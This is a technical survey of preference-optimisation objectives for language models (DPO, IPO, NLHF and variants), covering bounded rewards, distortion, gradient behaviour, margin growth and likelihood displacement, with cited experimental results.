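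The bound on the payoff also matters in this game. Replacing win probabilities with log-odds would raise the share of y3 from about half to 68%. If judges always chose y1 over y2, the share of y3 would be one half with win probabilities and 100% with log-odds. Although y2 beats y3 three times in four, its loss to y1 would be infinite under log-odds, making any use of y2 too risky.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online IPO, which collects preferences on new responses during training, as equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm for NLHF. Ordinary IPO keeps μ fixed, so nothing prevents the trained policy from losing to responses that μ rarely produces.

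Zhang and Ranganath class both NLHF and RLHF as win-rate optimisation, which directly raises the average Ψ(p) of the policy's own responses. They exclude the IPO loss because it is computed on fixed pairs, although its underlying objective is a win rate. For DPO and similar direct methods, they prove that a lower loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. But in their experiments, win-rate optimisation did worse than expected from theory, and optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. Differences between the ideal optima may therefore matter less in practice than how close training gets to any of them.

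### Average utility when judges disagree

A win rate measures how many people prefer a response, but not how strongly they prefer it. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of reader who value summaries as follows.

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

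Each reader chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model. The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but readers prefer it to each of the others 50.3% of the time, so both DPO and IPO rank it first. The log-odds objective also ranks it first, because any increasing function gives 50.3% a higher value than 50%.

An unbounded Ψ therefore can't restore the strength of individual preferences. One reader's log-odds equal that reader's reward gap, and averaging them over readers would give the correct average gap of −0.33 for medium against long. But preference training pools the readers' choices first, and taking the log-odds afterwards gives +0.01. Calculating each reader's log-odds before averaging would require many comparisons per reader and a record of who made each one. Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons.

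A similar discrepancy appears in data from a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. With rewards estimated for three political groups, the third of the four answers had the highest win rate, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A moderate change in the answers used for comparison also changed which answer had the highest win rate. Because the rewards came from a model of the survey answers, the example demonstrates the discrepancy on realistic data but does not measure utility directly.

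Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss in average utility can be. They measure it by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over populations. They assume that each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1 and that people choose y over y′ with probability σ(κ(u(y) − u(y′))), where κ, which they write as β, sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. Their main results also assume unlimited comparisons and a policy that can take any form on a single prompt.

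If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (κ/2)·(1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)).

When people choose their best response over their worst 99% of the time, κ is 4.6 and D is about 2.3. The proof uses a population in which 19% of people assign a utility of 1 to response *a* and 0 to every other response, while the other 81% assign 0 to *a* and 0.1 to every other response. At κ = 4.6, every pair splits almost exactly 50–50, so no choice of Ψ can distinguish *a* from the others, even though its average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08.

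NLHF achieves the optimal distortion, D, relative to the best policy under the same limit on KL divergence, and also when there is no limit. The utility-maximising policy is one of the opponents that NLHF must match, so converting win rates into utilities loses a factor of D only once. RLHF and DPO compare responses through μ, and the corresponding argument loses that factor twice. Without a KL limit, their distortion is at most D² and grows at least in proportion to κ. IPO also picks the response with the highest win rate in this setting, so it does no better. Since IPO's reward is bounded too, NLHF's advantage comes from its choice of opponent.

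With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with κ. This happens when the comparisons mostly involve a response *c* that the reference policy almost never gives. The limit keeps *c* rare, so the policy must mostly give *a* or *b*, but the ranking of those two depends mainly on how each does against *c*. At κ = 4.6, suppose 4% of people give *b* a utility of 1 and *a* and *c* a utility of 0, while the rest give *c* a utility of 1, *a* 0.22 and *b* 0. Then *b* beats *c* slightly more often than *a* does, although the average utility is 0.04 for *b* and 0.21 for *a*. IPO ranks *b* above *a* for the same reason. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF can be unbounded at any κ.

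Later work makes this look less like a general defect of RLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) studies RLHF with clipped rewards and attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between μ and the reference policy. Over a representative range of KL strengths, distortion grows roughly as κ times a bound on the log-ratio between the two distributions. When the distributions match, distortion is within a constant factor of the optimum. Collecting comparisons on responses from the reference policy therefore removes the worst case without changing the preference objective.

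These guarantees all apply to a single policy used for everyone. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend NLHF to policies that can depend on which groups a user belongs to. They simulated one comparison per person from human ratings of four coffees and measured the outcome on held-out ratings. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with NLHF, which suggests that information about the judges can help in cases where a better choice of Ψ cannot.

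### What compression removes

When judges share one underlying reward and differ only by random error, log-odds measure the strength of a preference, and a bounded reward loses some of that information. Suppose three responses have Bradley–Terry rewards of 0, 5 and 10, and nearly all the opponents in μ are as bad as the worst of the three. Their win rates are then about 0.5, 0.993 and 0.99995. At β = 0.1, IPO's objective multiplies the odds of the middle response over the worst by about 139, but the odds of the best over the middle by only 1.07. The log-odds objective at β = 1 multiplies both by 148. A win rate against weak opponents can therefore separate bad responses from good ones while barely separating good from excellent. Stronger opponents would fix this, which is one reason to update μ as the policy improves.

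The differences that compression removes, those between very strong preferences, are also the hardest to estimate, since a small sample of labels is usually unanimous whether the true preference is 99% or 99.99%. Some developers discard preference strength earlier, by replacing several judges' labels with the majority vote. Preferences of 51% and 99% then become the same label, and neither a bounded nor an unbounded objective can recover the difference. Halpern and colleagues explain that rewards fitted to these labels rank responses by how many other responses they beat by majority vote.

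## Gradients and the size of the margin in direct preference training

Direct preference methods rarely train long enough to reach the optimum of their objective, so the path towards it matters as well. On a single pair, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the policy's parameters is

L′(h)·(∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)).

The reference policy drops out of the brackets because it does not change during training. The remaining terms are the same for every loss that depends on the policy only through the log-ratio margin h, so the slope L′(h) determines how strongly a pair changes the policy and at what margin it stops doing so. Because h is a difference, no loss of this kind controls the probability of either response separately, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out for IPO.

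### The slopes of the DPO, IPO and hinge losses

| Method | Loss on one pair | Slope with respect to h |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | −β·σ(−βh) |
| IPO | β(h − 1/(2β))² | 2βh − 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − βh) | −β below h = 1/β, 0 above it |

The hinge loss comes from SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, note that SLiC applies the loss to the plain difference in log-probabilities and keeps the policy near the reference with a separate term that rewards high probability on the reference policy's responses. The version in the table uses h and β instead so that it can be compared with DPO.

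Training widens the margin when the slope is negative and narrows it when the slope is positive. The slopes at β = 0.1 are as follows.

| h | DPO | IPO | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −0.099 | −11 | −0.1 |
| 0 | −0.05 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | −0.038 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 50 | −0.0007 | +9 | 0 |

DPO's slope is β times the gap between the label, which is 1, and the predicted preference probability σ(βh). This gap is always above 0 and never exceeds 1, so the slope never reaches zero and its magnitude never exceeds β. IPO's slope is proportional to the difference between the margin and its target of 5, so it is zero at the target, changes sign beyond it, and can grow without bound.

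The hinge loss has a bounded slope that reaches zero, but it ignores how strong a preference is. If many judges label the same pair, the margin that minimizes the DPO or IPO loss depends on the share who agree, whereas the hinge loss is minimized at 1/β for any majority short of unanimity, whether 51% or 99%.

IPO's figures also depend on a constant factor that varies between publications. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* writes the loss as (βh − 1/2)², which has the same minimum but a slope β times as large, so +9 becomes +0.9. The factor matters for plain gradient descent but much less for Adam, the usual optimiser, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes.

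Changing β in DPO rescales the gradient and also changes how it varies with h. At β = 0.5, the gradient for a pair with h = −50 is five times as large as at β = 0.1, while for a pair with h = 50 it is about 100 million times smaller. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a filter that removes well-separated pairs from training. They cite earlier results in which raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on pairs with similar rewards, and raised it from 7% to 31% on pairs with very different ones. β also sets how far the optimal policy may move, so we can't tell from these results how much of the effect comes from filtering.

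### Why DPO's margin keeps growing

Suppose that training could adjust the margin of one pair directly, as a free number that starts at zero. Under gradient descent with very small steps, DPO's margin would rise at a rate of β·σ(−βh). Let t be the training time, meaning the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The solution is then

h + (e^(βh) − 1)/β = βt.

For large t, the exponential dominates and h is close to log(β²t)/β. Each tenfold increase in training time adds log(10)/β to the margin, or 23 when β = 0.1. The margin passes 5 at t = 115, 50 at about 15,000 and 73 at about 150,000. IPO's margin comes within 1% of its target at t = 23 and stays there.

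In a real model, all pairs share the same parameters. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) handles this by replacing each margin with a linear approximation around the starting parameters. Every pair then becomes a fixed vector, equal to β times the difference in brackets in the first formula of this section, and DPO becomes logistic regression on these vectors. If a single change to the parameters can make every margin positive, the data are separable. For separable data, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the parameters under gradient descent converge in direction but not in size. The direction is the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for parameters of a given size. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) gives an explicit lower bound on the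 growth. After t steps with learning rate η, the part of the parameters that separates the data is at least

log(t)/γ + log(ηγ²/2)/γ,

where γ is the largest margin that parameters of unit length can give to all pairs at once.

Preference data are probably often separable for a large model. If the vectors for the pairs are linearly independent, some parameter change can set each margin to any chosen value, whether the labels are right or wrong. Independence is possible whenever there are more parameters than pairs, and a model with billions of parameters may be trained on only tens of thousands of pairs. Two opposite labels on the same pair rule out independence, because their vectors point in opposite directions. The linear approximation becomes less accurate as the parameters move further from their starting values, so logarithmic growth only roughly describes a long training run.

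### Early stopping, learning rates and wrong labels

Because no finite margin is optimal on separable data, the length of a DPO run helps determine how far the policy moves. Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping as an implicit constraint, which for gradient descent resembles a limit on the distance between the initial and final parameters. The exact stopping point matters even late in training, although the margin grows only logarithmically. At β = 0.1, doubling the training time adds about 7 to the margin, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by roughly 1,000.

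Results on classifiers can mislead here because a classifier's decisions depend only on the sign of its score, whereas a language model's responses also depend on the size of the margin. A larger score does a classifier no harm, and Soudry and colleagues explain why further training can help even after the training error has reached zero and the validation loss has started to rise. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study contextual preference accuracy, which depends only on the sign of the margin. It is the share of comparisons in which training has shifted the policy towards the response that the judge prefers. They prove that it falls short of its best possible value by at most √2 times the square root of the excess DPO loss, so an excess of 0.0001 means a shortfall of at most 1.4 percentage points. Once every training margin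 is positive, this accuracy cannot rise further on the training pairs, but DPO keeps moving the policy, so a developer who watches only preference accuracy could miss a large drift from the reference policy. Wills and colleagues caution that the measure does not establish that responses are better.

The learning rate poses opposite problems for the two methods. In DPO, the slope of the loss shrinks as the margin grows, which slows further growth, but a developer can accidentally undo this slowing. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that the direction of a linear classifier converges at a rate of only 1/log(t) with a fixed step size, and that increasing the step size to offset the vanishing gradient improves the rate to log(t)/√t. Faster convergence helps a classifier, but in DPO larger steps also widen the margins faster. Adam partly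 offsets the shrinking gradient too, because it divides a small gradient by an average of other small gradients. A DPO run with Adam can therefore widen its margins faster than logarithmically.

IPO can overshoot its target margin. If the margin could be optimized directly, each step of plain gradient descent would multiply its distance from the target by 1 − 2βη, where η is the learning rate, so the distance would grow if η exceeded 1/β. A DPO step would change such a margin by at most ηβ. Clipping the whole gradient, which is common practice, limits the size of IPO's steps, but a single pair far from its target can still determine most of an update's direction.

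Wrong labels also affect DPO and IPO differently. Suppose that a DPO run with β = 0.1 has fitted most of its correct pairs at h = 50, and that this has pushed one mislabelled pair to h = −50. The loss is now 148 times as steep for the mislabelled pair as for each correct one, so a small minority of wrong labels can supply most of the gradient late in training. The limit on DPO's slope still helps, because the loss for any pair can be at most twice as steep as for a new pair at h = 0. In IPO, the loss for the same mislabelled pair would be 11 times as steep as for a new one. However, IPO's correct pairs counteract the wrong label more strongly, since any movement away from the target produces a gradient back towards it, while DPO's correct pairs produce little gradient until their margins have fallen a long way. If the model has the capacity to fit the mislabelled pair as well, IPO stops at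 a margin of 5 in favour of the wrong response and DPO continues past it.

### Loss curvature and its guarantees

The curvature, or second derivative, of the DPO loss is β²·σ(βh)·σ(−βh), which peaks at β²/4 when h = 0 and then shrinks roughly as e^(−βh). The curvature of the IPO loss is 2β everywhere. When a loss has little curvature, very different margins have almost the same loss, so we can infer little about the policy from the loss. At β = 0.1, DPO's loss differs by less than 0.007 between h = 50 and h = 100, although the odds of the two responses differ by a factor of e^50.

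Agarwal and colleagues turn this observation into a guarantee. Let π* be the policy whose margins minimise the expected loss on every pair, and suppose that the trained policy π has an expected loss within δ of the minimum. Then, averaged over prompts,

KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(δ/c) + √(Cδ/c) + (e^R/2)·(Cδ/c).

Here c is the curvature around the optimum, and R is the largest possible size of a margin. C measures coverage and is large when the training data include few of the responses that π* would give. For IPO, c is constant, but for DPO it shrinks exponentially as R grows, so large margins weaken DPO's guarantee through both c and e^R. The plain hinge has no curvature on either side of its corner, so it fails the theorem's conditions for most margins.

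The theorem favours a squared loss, but it does not establish that IPO's policy is better, because each loss has its own π* and the guarantee covers only the distance to that policy. DPO's π* exists if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, whereas the squared loss needs preference probabilities that increase linearly with the reward gap, which Agarwal and colleagues accept is less realistic. The bound is also too loose to give a useful numerical estimate, since e^R exceeds 10^31 at a margin of 73.

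They also trained models to summarise Reddit posts, starting from a T5 model with 770 million parameters that they had fine-tuned on human summaries. They had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare each trained model's summaries with those of the starting model. They chose β from 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for each loss. DPO did best at 0.1. The squared loss, which they wrote as (βh − 1)², performed similarly at all three values, and they reported its results at 0.5, where its target margin is 2.

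Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. DPO peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared loss stayed near its peak. At the end of training, DPO had an average margin of 73.2 and an estimated curvature of 0.00066, compared with 4.7 and 2.0 for the squared loss. Part of the difference in margins comes from β, since the averages are 7.3 and 2.3 in units of βh. The reported curvatures are also consistent with these units. Per unit of h, the curvatures differ even more, at about 7 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO and 0.5 for the squared loss.

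DPO's collapse is consistent with the theory, but the experiment cannot isolate curvature as the cause. The squared loss has both constant curvature and a finite target, and either could explain its stability. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that DPO collapsed because of the steep fall in the log-probabilities of both responses that accompanied the collapse. DPO's curvature also depends on the margin, so anything that keeps the margin small keeps the curvature from vanishing.

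### Label smoothing

The label smoothing mentioned earlier gives DPO a finite target without changing to a squared loss. If ε is the assumed probability that a label is wrong, the loss on one pair is

−(1 − ε)·log σ(βh) − ε·log σ(−βh).

The slope is β(ε − σ(−βh)). It is zero when the predicted probability of the recorded preference equals 1 − ε, or

h = log((1 − ε)/ε)/β.

With 10% smoothing and β = 0.1, the target is h = 22. The slope is −0.04 at h = 0 and +0.009 at h = 50, and it stays between −0.09 and +0.01. Smoothing therefore combines a finite target with a bounded slope, which neither DPO nor IPO does. The pull towards the target from above is weak, at most a ninth as strong as the strongest pull from below. The curvature at the target is 0.09β², about a third of its maximum.

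The target shrinks as β grows, so the KL penalty again has an effect, even when the labels are unanimous. But the limit is loose at the usual settings. A margin of 22 multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, whereas IPO's target of 5 multiplies them by 148. To match IPO's target, a developer would have to set ε to about 38%, whatever the value of β. Smoothing also shares IPO's weakness of giving every pair with a single label the same target.

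### Response length and fixed targets

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so h is also a sum over tokens. A fixed target for h therefore requires a smaller average change per token in longer responses. Suppose each response contributes half of a margin of 5. The average token of the preferred response becomes 13% more likely if each response has 20 tokens, but only 0.5% more likely if each has 500. DPO has no fixed target, but the slope of its loss also depends on the summed margin, so long pairs reach the flat part of the loss after smaller changes per token.

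A difference in length can create a margin even when training raises the likelihood of both responses' tokens equally. If every token becomes 1% more likely, a preferred response of 500 tokens and a rejected one of 100 tokens have a margin of about 4, compared with IPO's target of 5 at β = 0.1.

Averaging the log-ratio over tokens removes this effect. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) divide each response's log-ratio by the response's length, subtract an offset that depends on how strongly the judge preferred the response, and divide the result by a learned scale for each prompt. They prove that differences in length alone can distort such a scale when the log-ratios are summed rather than averaged. With Llama 3.1 8B, a reward model favored their averaged version over DPO in 68% of comparisons on 400 prompts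 and 65% on 800. The averaged version's responses were also shorter. The method also adds the offset and the scale, so averaging may account for only part of the gain.

Averaging over tokens weakens bounded objectives, because a fixed target for the average allows a larger total shift in longer responses. For example, a difference of 0.1 per token between two responses of 500 tokens is a summed margin of 50. The limit that IPO's reward places on the density ratio of a whole response therefore no longer applies.

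### ξ-DPO and its ratio reward

Fan and colleagues build a bounded margin from averaged log-probabilities. Their starting point is SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which uses DPO's logistic loss but drops the reference policy, averages over tokens, and subtracts a fixed offset from the margin. Let a_w and a_l be the average log-probability per token of the preferred and rejected responses. ξ-DPO uses the ratio

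m = (a_w − a_l)/|a_w + a_l|.

The log-probabilities a_w and a_l are never positive, so m = (a_w − a_l)/|a_w + a_l| always lies between −1 and 1. The loss is the square of ξ − m, where ξ is a target, except that a LeakyReLU shrinks the difference once m exceeds ξ. The slope is zero at the target and close to zero beyond it, so pairs that have overshot the target have little effect on training. Each update treats the denominator of m as a constant, so the slope with respect to a_w − a_l contains the factor 1/|a_w + a_l|, which can become large when the model is nearly certain of both responses.

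Only the ratio m is bounded, so the gap in log-probability per token can still grow. Average log-probabilities of −1 and −3 give m = 0.5, and so do −10 and −30, although the gap is ten times as large. Because the loss also contains no reference policy, it does not limit how far the trained policy drifts from its starting point.

Fan and colleagues set ξ to the 95th percentile of m in the untrained model when a strong reward model labelled the pairs, and to the 99.9th percentile when a weaker one did. The win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, were as follows.

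| Model and source of labels | Before training | DPO | IPO | SimPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, weaker reward model | 19.0 | 20.3 | 22.3 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, weaker reward model | 24.0 | 40.2 | 35.9 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, stronger reward model | 24.0 | 51.9 | 40.6 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, stronger reward model | 48.7 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 72.4 | 75.4 |

ξ-DPO is ahead in every row, but SimPO, whose margin is unbounded, already achieves more than half of the gain over DPO in three of the four. The remaining lead of two to three points is the part that the bounded ratio and its target could explain. On a task that required the model to write database queries, where running the query shows whether it is correct, ξ-DPO scored 69.0% and SimPO 68.7%. IPO did worse than DPO on three of the four rows, so a finite target does not reliably improve a model's responses.

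The most informative test removed LeakyReLU, so that the loss pulled pairs back to the target when they overshot it, as IPO does. For Llama 3 with the stronger reward model, the win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, lower than before training. With a version of LeakyReLU whose slope is zero beyond the target, the win rate was 57.2%. Evidently this method needs to avoid pulling such pairs back. The result does not carry over directly to IPO, which does pull pairs back and still reached 40.6% on the same model. One difference is that IPO measures its margin relative to the reference policy, so every pair starts at zero, while in ξ-DPO some pairs exceed the target before training begins.

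The target for a bounded margin can still be set too high. When Fan and colleagues raised ξ from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile on the same Llama 3 data, the win rate fell to 19.2% and the model began to repeat itself. Smaller changes, between the 90th and 95th percentiles, changed the win rate by about one point.

### Clipped ratios in Proximal Preference Optimization

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, limit the change in each update instead of the margin. Their method, P²O, borrows clipping from PPO but needs neither a reward model nor PPO's critic. Before training on a batch, it saves a copy of the current policy, π_old. It then multiplies the implicit reward of each response by the ratio

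ρ = π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x)

and takes the difference between the two responses. A second version of this difference limits ρ to a range such as 0.85 to 1.15. P²O puts the smaller of the two into DPO's logistic loss, adds a KL penalty towards the reference policy, and takes several steps on the batch before it saves a new copy.

If every ratio stays within that range, one batch can change h by at most log(1.15/0.85), or about 0.30. But each batch starts from a new copy, so these changes can add up, and 100 batches could change h by 30. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the implicit rewards can still grow without bound.

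Their formula does not support their further claim that a response contributes no gradient once its ratio has left the range. Clipping holds the multiplier ρ constant, but the implicit reward it multiplies still depends on the policy, so the response contributes a gradient of roughly the same size as in DPO. That gradient shrinks only as the logistic loss flattens, and clipping does not create a finite target.

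Liu and colleagues ran small experiments, training GPT-2 models with up to 355 million parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion, using 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs from each of three datasets. P²O ranked more test pairs correctly than DPO in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, tied in one, and did worse in two (63% against 77%, and 73% against 80%). With 100 test pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about five points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. For Llama 3.2 on one dataset, every method ranked fewer than half the test pairs correctly.

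On the smallest model, the average KL divergence per token at the end of training was 0.87 for P²O, 1.13 for DPO and 0.87 for IPO. Without clipping, P²O's divergence rose to about 61, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that clipping is essential. Clipping seems mainly to control an instability that the multiplier ρ introduces, since DPO's divergence stayed near 1 without it. Even with clipping, P²O's training was stable with three steps per batch but not with five, when the margin and the divergence both exceeded 60 and accuracy collapsed.

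## Why preferred responses can lose probability in DPO

The log-ratio margin h is a difference, so training can widen it without making the preferred response more likely. Both responses can lose probability, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Suppose the reference policy gives each response in a pair a probability of 10%. A policy that gives the preferred response 20% and the rejected response 5% has the same margin as one that gives them 4% and 1%, although the second policy makes the preferred response less likely than it was under the reference policy.

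| | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0 |
| Policy A | 15% | 0.3% | 84.7% | 3.9 |
| Policy B | 5% | 0.1% | 94.9% | 3.9 |

At β = 0.1, policies A and B both lower the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.52, even though B gives the preferred response only half as often as the reference policy does. A and B also have the same IPO loss, because IPO's finite target limits the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but doesn't constrain how high or low those probabilities are overall.

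Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a decrease in both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses during training. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### Degenerate optima of the DPO loss

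In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) work out which policies minimise the DPO loss in a simple setting with no prompt, where each response has its own free parameter and appears in only one pair. They prove that a policy is optimal exactly when it gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every preferred response a positive probability, however small. A softmax policy can only approach this. With 1,000 pairs, a policy could give each preferred response a probability of one in a billion, put the remaining 99.9999% on text that never appears in the data, and still have a loss of zero.

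Changing β doesn't help, because the loss approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity, whatever the value of β. It only changes how long a run takes to reach a given margin. Fisch and colleagues consider their assumptions fairly realistic for large models trained on sparsely labelled pairs.

The theorem establishes which policies are optimal, but not which of them training will find. In this setting, gradient descent from the reference policy would find a good one, because each update raises the preferred response's score, lowers the rejected response's score by the same amount and leaves the scores of unseen text unchanged. The preferred responses therefore gain probability. Displacement can occur only if responses share parameters, as they do in any real language model.

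### The bag-of-words case

The simplest model with shared parameters is a bag-of-words model, which has one score θ_i for each token and chooses every token independently of the others. If c(y) counts how often each token occurs in a response of n tokens, then

log π(y) = c(y)·θ − n·log Σ e^(θ_i).

Fisch and colleagues start all scores at zero and train on one pair of equally long responses. Because the lengths match, the normalising term cancels, which leaves h = Δ·θ, where Δ = c(y_w) − c(y_l). Gradient descent therefore changes only the scores of tokens that one response uses more often than the other.

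For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of ten words and a judge prefers "the film was good" to "the film was bad". Training raises the score of "good" and lowers the score of "bad" by the same amount.

| h | "the film was good" | "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| 2 | 0.018% | 0.36% |
| 5 | 0.007% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.000025% | 81% |

The preferred sentence gains probability at first, then loses almost all of it to a string that repeats the one word that made the sentence better. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability never rises during training, and that the probability moves to strings made up only of the tokens with the largest entry in Δ. The decline is faster when the two responses are similar, so a developer who stops training early enough to protect similar pairs may undertrain on distinct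 ones.

In this example, IPO at β = 0.1 would stop at h = 5, where the preferred sentence has lost 28% of its initial probability, whereas DPO would keep increasing h. A finite target therefore limits the loss here but does not prevent it. Real language models choose each word based on the words before it, so they are less prone to this kind of repetition, but they too can extend the difference between two responses beyond the preferred one.

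### Why unlikely tokens dominate the gradient

The derivative of log π with respect to π is 1/π, which grows as the probability shrinks. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, use this to explain why the rejected response has so much influence. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to its probability is

β·σ(−βh)/π_θ(y_l|x).

The sigmoid factor shrinks as π_θ(y_l|x) falls, but for β below 1 it shrinks too slowly to offset the division by π_θ(y_l|x). The derivative for the preferred response has the same numerator, so for policies A and B above, the rejected response's derivative is 50 times as large.

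Cho and colleagues warn that this derivative leads to unbounded updates. But training changes probabilities only through the logits, the scores that a language model outputs for each token and that a softmax turns into probabilities. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that the gradient of −log p(token) with respect to the logits is p − y, where y is 1 for the token in question and 0 for all others. No entry of this vector exceeds 1 in size. The entry for the token's own logit grows as the token becomes less likely, from 0.1 in size at a probability of 0.9 to 0.999 at a probability of 0.001.

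Lowering the probability of an unlikely token also raises the other logits in proportion to their tokens' probabilities, so the most likely token gains the most. Suppose that three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and a gradient step of size 1 lowers the probability of the last one. The first rises to 95.6%, while the second falls to 4.3% even though the step did not target it. Luo and colleagues call this the squeezing effect, a term they take from Ren and Sutherland.

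When the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text, the preferred token's gradient cancels this side effect. After the first word where the two responses differ, their tokens follow different text, so the cancellation fails and the changes can spread to the preferred response through shared parameters.

A preferred response may lose most of its probability through very few tokens. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) compared token log-probabilities before and after DPO training of Llama 3.1 8B. Most changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in each response was typically about 10. One drop of that size makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely. Im and colleagues suggest that this is why DPO can improve a model's writing while making the preferred responses much less likely.

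### Experiments on likelihood displacement

Earlier researchers attributed the fall in preferred responses' probability to limited model capacity, long responses, large numbers of training examples or the supervised fine-tuning that comes first. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary for the fall. They ran DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

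| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
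| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

Displacement was benign when the two answers had opposite meanings, but when their meanings were similar, tokens with the opposite meaning often gained probability. Razin and colleagues found similar results in models without supervised fine-tuning, and when they replaced DPO with IPO.

Their explanation is geometric. The model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and computes each token's logit as the inner product of this vector with a vector for the token. Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, and any other token whose vector points that way gains too. Suppose, to simplify, that each token's vector is a single number running from negative to affirmative: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No"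 and +1 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training moves the hidden embedding in the affirmative direction. A move of one unit changes the logits by −2, −1 and +1. "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. (Training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which works in favour of "No".)

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

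⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

They ran DPO on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, using pairs of responses that the models had generated. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell similarly. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented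 the fall. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

### Bounded-DPO

Cho and colleagues limit how much a model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. In the DPO loss, they replace that response's probability with a mixture of the trained and reference policies,

π_mix = λ·π_θ + (1 − λ)·π_ref,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. The loss on one pair becomes

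−log σ(β·[log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_mix(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]).

π_mix never falls below (1 − λ)·π_ref, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. At the recommended setting of λ = 0.5, the rejected response can therefore add at most log 2, or about 0.69, to the margin, and any further gain has to come from the preferred response.

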